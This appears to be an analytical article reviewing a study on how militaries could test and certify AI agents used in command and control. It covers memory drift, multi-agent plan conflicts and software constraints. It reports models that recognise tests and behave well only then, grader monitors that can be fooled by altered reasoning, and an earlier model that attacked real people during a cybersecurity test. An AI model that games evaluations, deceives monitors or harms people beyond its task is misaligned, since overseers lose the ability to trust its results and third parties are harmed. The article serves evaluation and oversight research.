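Richard and colleagues place the problem in the argument that connects the test results to the claim. The results may be accurate and the claim well written, but it no longer follows that the agent will do in service what it did in the trial. In the drone's assurance case, configuration records supported this inference by showing that the fielded drones matched the tested ones, but matching software is not enough to support it for an agent.

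Richard and colleagues reached this conclusion by reasoning about documents and ran no experiments. They used only public sources, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and informal practice on test ranges may be better than the manuals suggest. They also interviewed a dozen experts found through personal contacts. An experiment is hardly needed to show that a changing memory makes old results less certain, but this study does not establish how often that would matter in a real headquarters.

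### Two tests that an agent could pass

#### A picture of ships at sea

In one of the study's five scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships around a naval task group. It queries radars, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports to fill gaps, and each watch officer takes over the picture from the previous one. Suppose the developers claim that the picture stays accurate throughout a deployment. Testers run ten four-hour watches, clearing the agent's memory before each, and find no false entries.

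The agent stores its own conclusions alongside what the sensors detected, without marking which is which. On the second day it might guess from a brief radar track that a vessel is a fishing boat. Two weeks later the entry still reads "fishing boat", and the officer on watch cannot tell that no one has seen the vessel.

If the agent stores one such wrong guess every 50 watches and never removes it, it would have an 82 per cent chance of getting through the ten test watches without a false entry. After 20 days at sea, with six watches a day, its picture would contain an average of 2.4 false entries. The test therefore supports a claim about single watches that begin with an empty memory, but not the claim about a deployment. Since nobody has changed the software, the configuration records still match and no rule requires a new test.

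Erasing the agent's memory at every change of watch would make the test relevant again but remove the main reason for having the agent. Testers could instead run trials that last as long as a deployment, or start some trials with memories saved from earlier long trials. Developers could also make the agent label each memory entry as an observation or a guess, so that an officer knows which entries to check.

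#### A plan from three subagents

In another scenario, an agent helps to plan a campaign. It delegates supplies to one subagent, strikes to another and intelligence collection to a third, then combines their plans. Suppose testers give each subagent 60 planning problems and all the plans are valid. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this result supports the claim that each subagent produces an invalid plan less than 5 per cent of the time.

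In service, the supply plan delivers fuel to a forward airfield on day three, but the strike plan has aircraft refuel there on day two, and the collection plan doesn't send a drone to confirm the target until day four. Each plan works on its own assumptions, but together they send aircraft to refuel at an airfield that has no fuel and then attack a target that no one has confirmed. More tests of the separate subagents would not reveal the conflict. Staff officers used to find such conflicts by talking to each other, but the orchestrator has replaced those conversations.

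Testers therefore have to examine the whole team of agents. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models that each complied with less than 3 per cent of harmful requests. An attacker who combined them obtained harmful results 43 per cent of the time. The experiment involved deliberate misuse rather than a military planning system, but it shows that scores for individual models can be misleading.

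Testing the whole team takes a lot of resources because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each new agent. The results can also be hard to interpret. Of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven had reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a small trial might not show whether a change to the team had helped.

Human staffs have the same faults as AI agents. Two staffs given the same problem can produce different plans, and officers can confuse guesses with facts. This is a good reason to compare agents with real staffs and not with perfection. Nobody demands 60 test problems from each staff before a war, but officers have years of training and a record that their superiors know. Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same moment in every headquarters, which is why Richard and colleagues suggest buying from more than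 one supplier.

### Ten narrower claims

The study does not conclude that militaries should give up on agents. It concludes that public evidence cannot support a broad claim such as "the agent is safe and effective", but that it could support narrower claims if the methods for testing them mature. It derives ten:

| Claim | What it would mean | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission | People trust the agent only in a stated role and context | Test scenarios sampled from that mission |
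| Correct sequences of actions | Testers can spot an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks good | Reviews of each recorded step |
| Executable constraints | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect | Proofs of the rules and attempts to break them |
| Discrimination | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeated runs from the same starting point |
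| Diagnosis | They can trace the change to its source and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and runs with altered memories |
| Correction | An authorised correction reaches everything that depends on the error in time | Tests of whether the agent really deletes or replaces old information |
| Composition | Testers can measure and explain how the team differs from its parts | Trials of the team in several arrangements |
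| Interfaces | They can observe the messages between agents and know their effects | Deliberately distorted messages |
| Attribution and propagation | They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread | Known faults inserted at different points |
| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Monitoring in trials and in service |

These claims describe what testers can find out about an agent, but they do not set a pass mark. Even if a team measured its agent's variation perfectly and found it far too large, the risk owner would still have to decide what to accept.

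#### Bounded missions

A bounded mission is a narrow, defined use. Developers of self-driving cars already state the roads, weather and speeds they designed a car for, then test scenarios within those limits. The package for the naval agent might specify that the agent advises one watch officer, uses five named sources and keeps its memory for no more than seven days.

The comparison with cars is imperfect, as Richard and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers can list types of road but not every trick an enemy might try. Some limits are still easy to enforce, since software can reject a sixth source and delete old memories.

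#### Judging the whole sequence

An agent can reach a correct answer through unsound or harmful steps. It might report a ship's correct position after relying on a week-old message that happened to still be accurate, or after deleting another user's file. A test that scores only the final answer would count both as successes. Testers therefore need a record of every step, including which tools the agent used, in what order and with what information.

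People cannot read thousands of such records, so some developers use another language model to grade them. This helps to find suspicious cases but is too unreliable for certification. In the first benchmark to compare such graders with expert judgements, none did well on every type of task. Graders can change their verdict when the instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. They can also be manipulated. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

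Simple checks avoid some of these problems. Software can verify that the agent consulted two sources before it changed a ship's identity, however the agent explains the change. This check cannot establish that the new identity is right.

#### Constraints in software

Constraints work like the drone's safety monitor. A separate program checks each command before it reaches a tool and blocks any that break a rule. For the agent that reassigns units, a rule might require the commander's approval before the agent moves a unit that is screening an attack. Engineers can verify the checking program without proving anything about the agent's plans.

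The protection depends on accurate data. If the database wrongly lists the screening unit as in reserve, the checker will let it leave. "Keep the main attack safe" is also too vague for software to enforce, so a team has to translate it into rules about particular units, times and permissions, and will probably miss some.

#### Measuring variation between runs

Testers measure variation by giving the agent the same task many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Suppose the planning agent produces an acceptable plan in 27 of 30 runs. Its true success rate on that task is probably between about 74 and 97 per cent. If it succeeds in 24 of 30 runs after a month in service, the drop could be due to chance, because an agent with a steady success rate of 85 per cent would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Without repeated runs, a team might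 reset an agent that is working properly or overlook a real decline.

If more runs confirm the decline, the team has to find the cause. It can replay a recorded run with the original tool responses, or change one part of the memory at a time and compare the results with those of an agent that has no memory. It can also keep a frozen copy of the agent that officials approved and give it some of the same live inputs. If the frozen copy lists a vessel as unknown and the fielded agent calls it a fishing boat, the team should find out what led the fielded agent to that label. The difference is not necessarily an error, since the fielded agent may have learned something true.

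Correcting an error requires finding every copy of it. The false "fishing boat" may already appear in a summary, in a subagent's notes and in a plan that sends a patrol elsewhere. Current designs often miss some of these copies, and in a fast operation the correction may arrive after the patrol has left.

### Expiry dates and named owners

Testers cannot gather some of this evidence before fielding. For example, no trial can reproduce the memory an agent will have after a month of war. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding an agent as a decision that officials must keep making, and want the remaining uncertainty to have an owner and expiry conditions.

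All evidence goes out of date, but evidence about an agent can do so without any visible event, so the package has to state in advance when each result expires. For the naval agent, the accuracy result might expire once the memory is seven days old. The named owner, perhaps the operations officer, would then have to clear the memory, order new tests or sign to accept the risk of continuing. The planning team's test result might expire when a new subagent joins, because testing that subagent alone would not show how the team behaves with it.

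American medical device regulators have a similar arrangement. They let manufacturers agree a plan for certain future changes beforehand, so that a change within the plan needs no fresh approval. A military version could allow an agent to learn new ship names but not to gain access to a new weapons database. None of this has been tried in command and control, and Richard and colleagues leave open how large a change should trigger new tests or a withdrawal. Setting an expiry date of seven days would be a judgement, and a team under pressure could easily choose thirty days instead.

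### Whether a person can supervise the agents

The official case for Agent Network relies on human judgement, which the study does not assess. The study identifies supervisability as an assumption that agents weaken, but derives no claims for it. Assessing supervisability would require experiments on people, which were outside the review. It would also require a measured baseline of the agent's performance, because nobody can say whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how good the agent is.

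Research on automation has found that more automation usually improves routine performance, but that people who only monitor a system notice failures later and need time to work out what is happening. If an agent produces 120 recommendations an hour, one officer has 30 seconds to review each. The agent is likely to produce the most recommendations during the busiest moments of a battle, leaving the officer the least time for each.

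A high approval rate does not show whether an officer catches dangerous recommendations. Suppose an officer approves 990 of 1,000 recommendations, and ten of the thousand were dangerous. The officer may have rejected all ten dangerous ones, or approved them all and rejected ten harmless ones. Richard and colleagues want forces to record rejections and the reasons for them. An exercise could go further by including recommendations that testers know to be bad and counting how many the officers catch. Until someone does this, the presence of an officer shows who is responsible for the decision, but not whether the officer would stop a bad one.

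### Models that suspect a test

Test results are also weaker evidence if an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model linked such suspicions to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for its Opus 5.5 model. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily cheat on it, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of how the suspicions changed the model's behaviour or by how much. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are also weakening. Monitoring an agent in service may therefore not make up for a doubtful test.

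Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe agent can recognise the test. Suppose a reviewer thinks an agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe agent passes a certain test 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent. A pass then raises the reviewer's confidence that the agent is safe from 50 to 83 per cent. If an unsafe agent instead recognises the test 80 per cent of the time and always behaves well when it does, it would pass 84 per cent of the time, and a pass would raise confidence only to 53 per cent. Running the same test again would add little, because the agent would probably recognise it again.

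*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. The paper examines an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

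An agent in a headquarters could make the same mistake in a real operation, since exercises and operations share much of their software and many message formats. Asking the agent whether it knows the rules would not test for this adequately. The Pentagon did not say in its announcement which models Agent Network uses, so its testers would have to measure this themselves. They could compare the agent's actions in exercises with its logged actions in low-risk service, where it has less reason to suspect a test. They should also put more weight on constraints that do not depend on the agent's beliefs, such as a program that blocks an unauthorised order whether or not the agent thinks the order is real.
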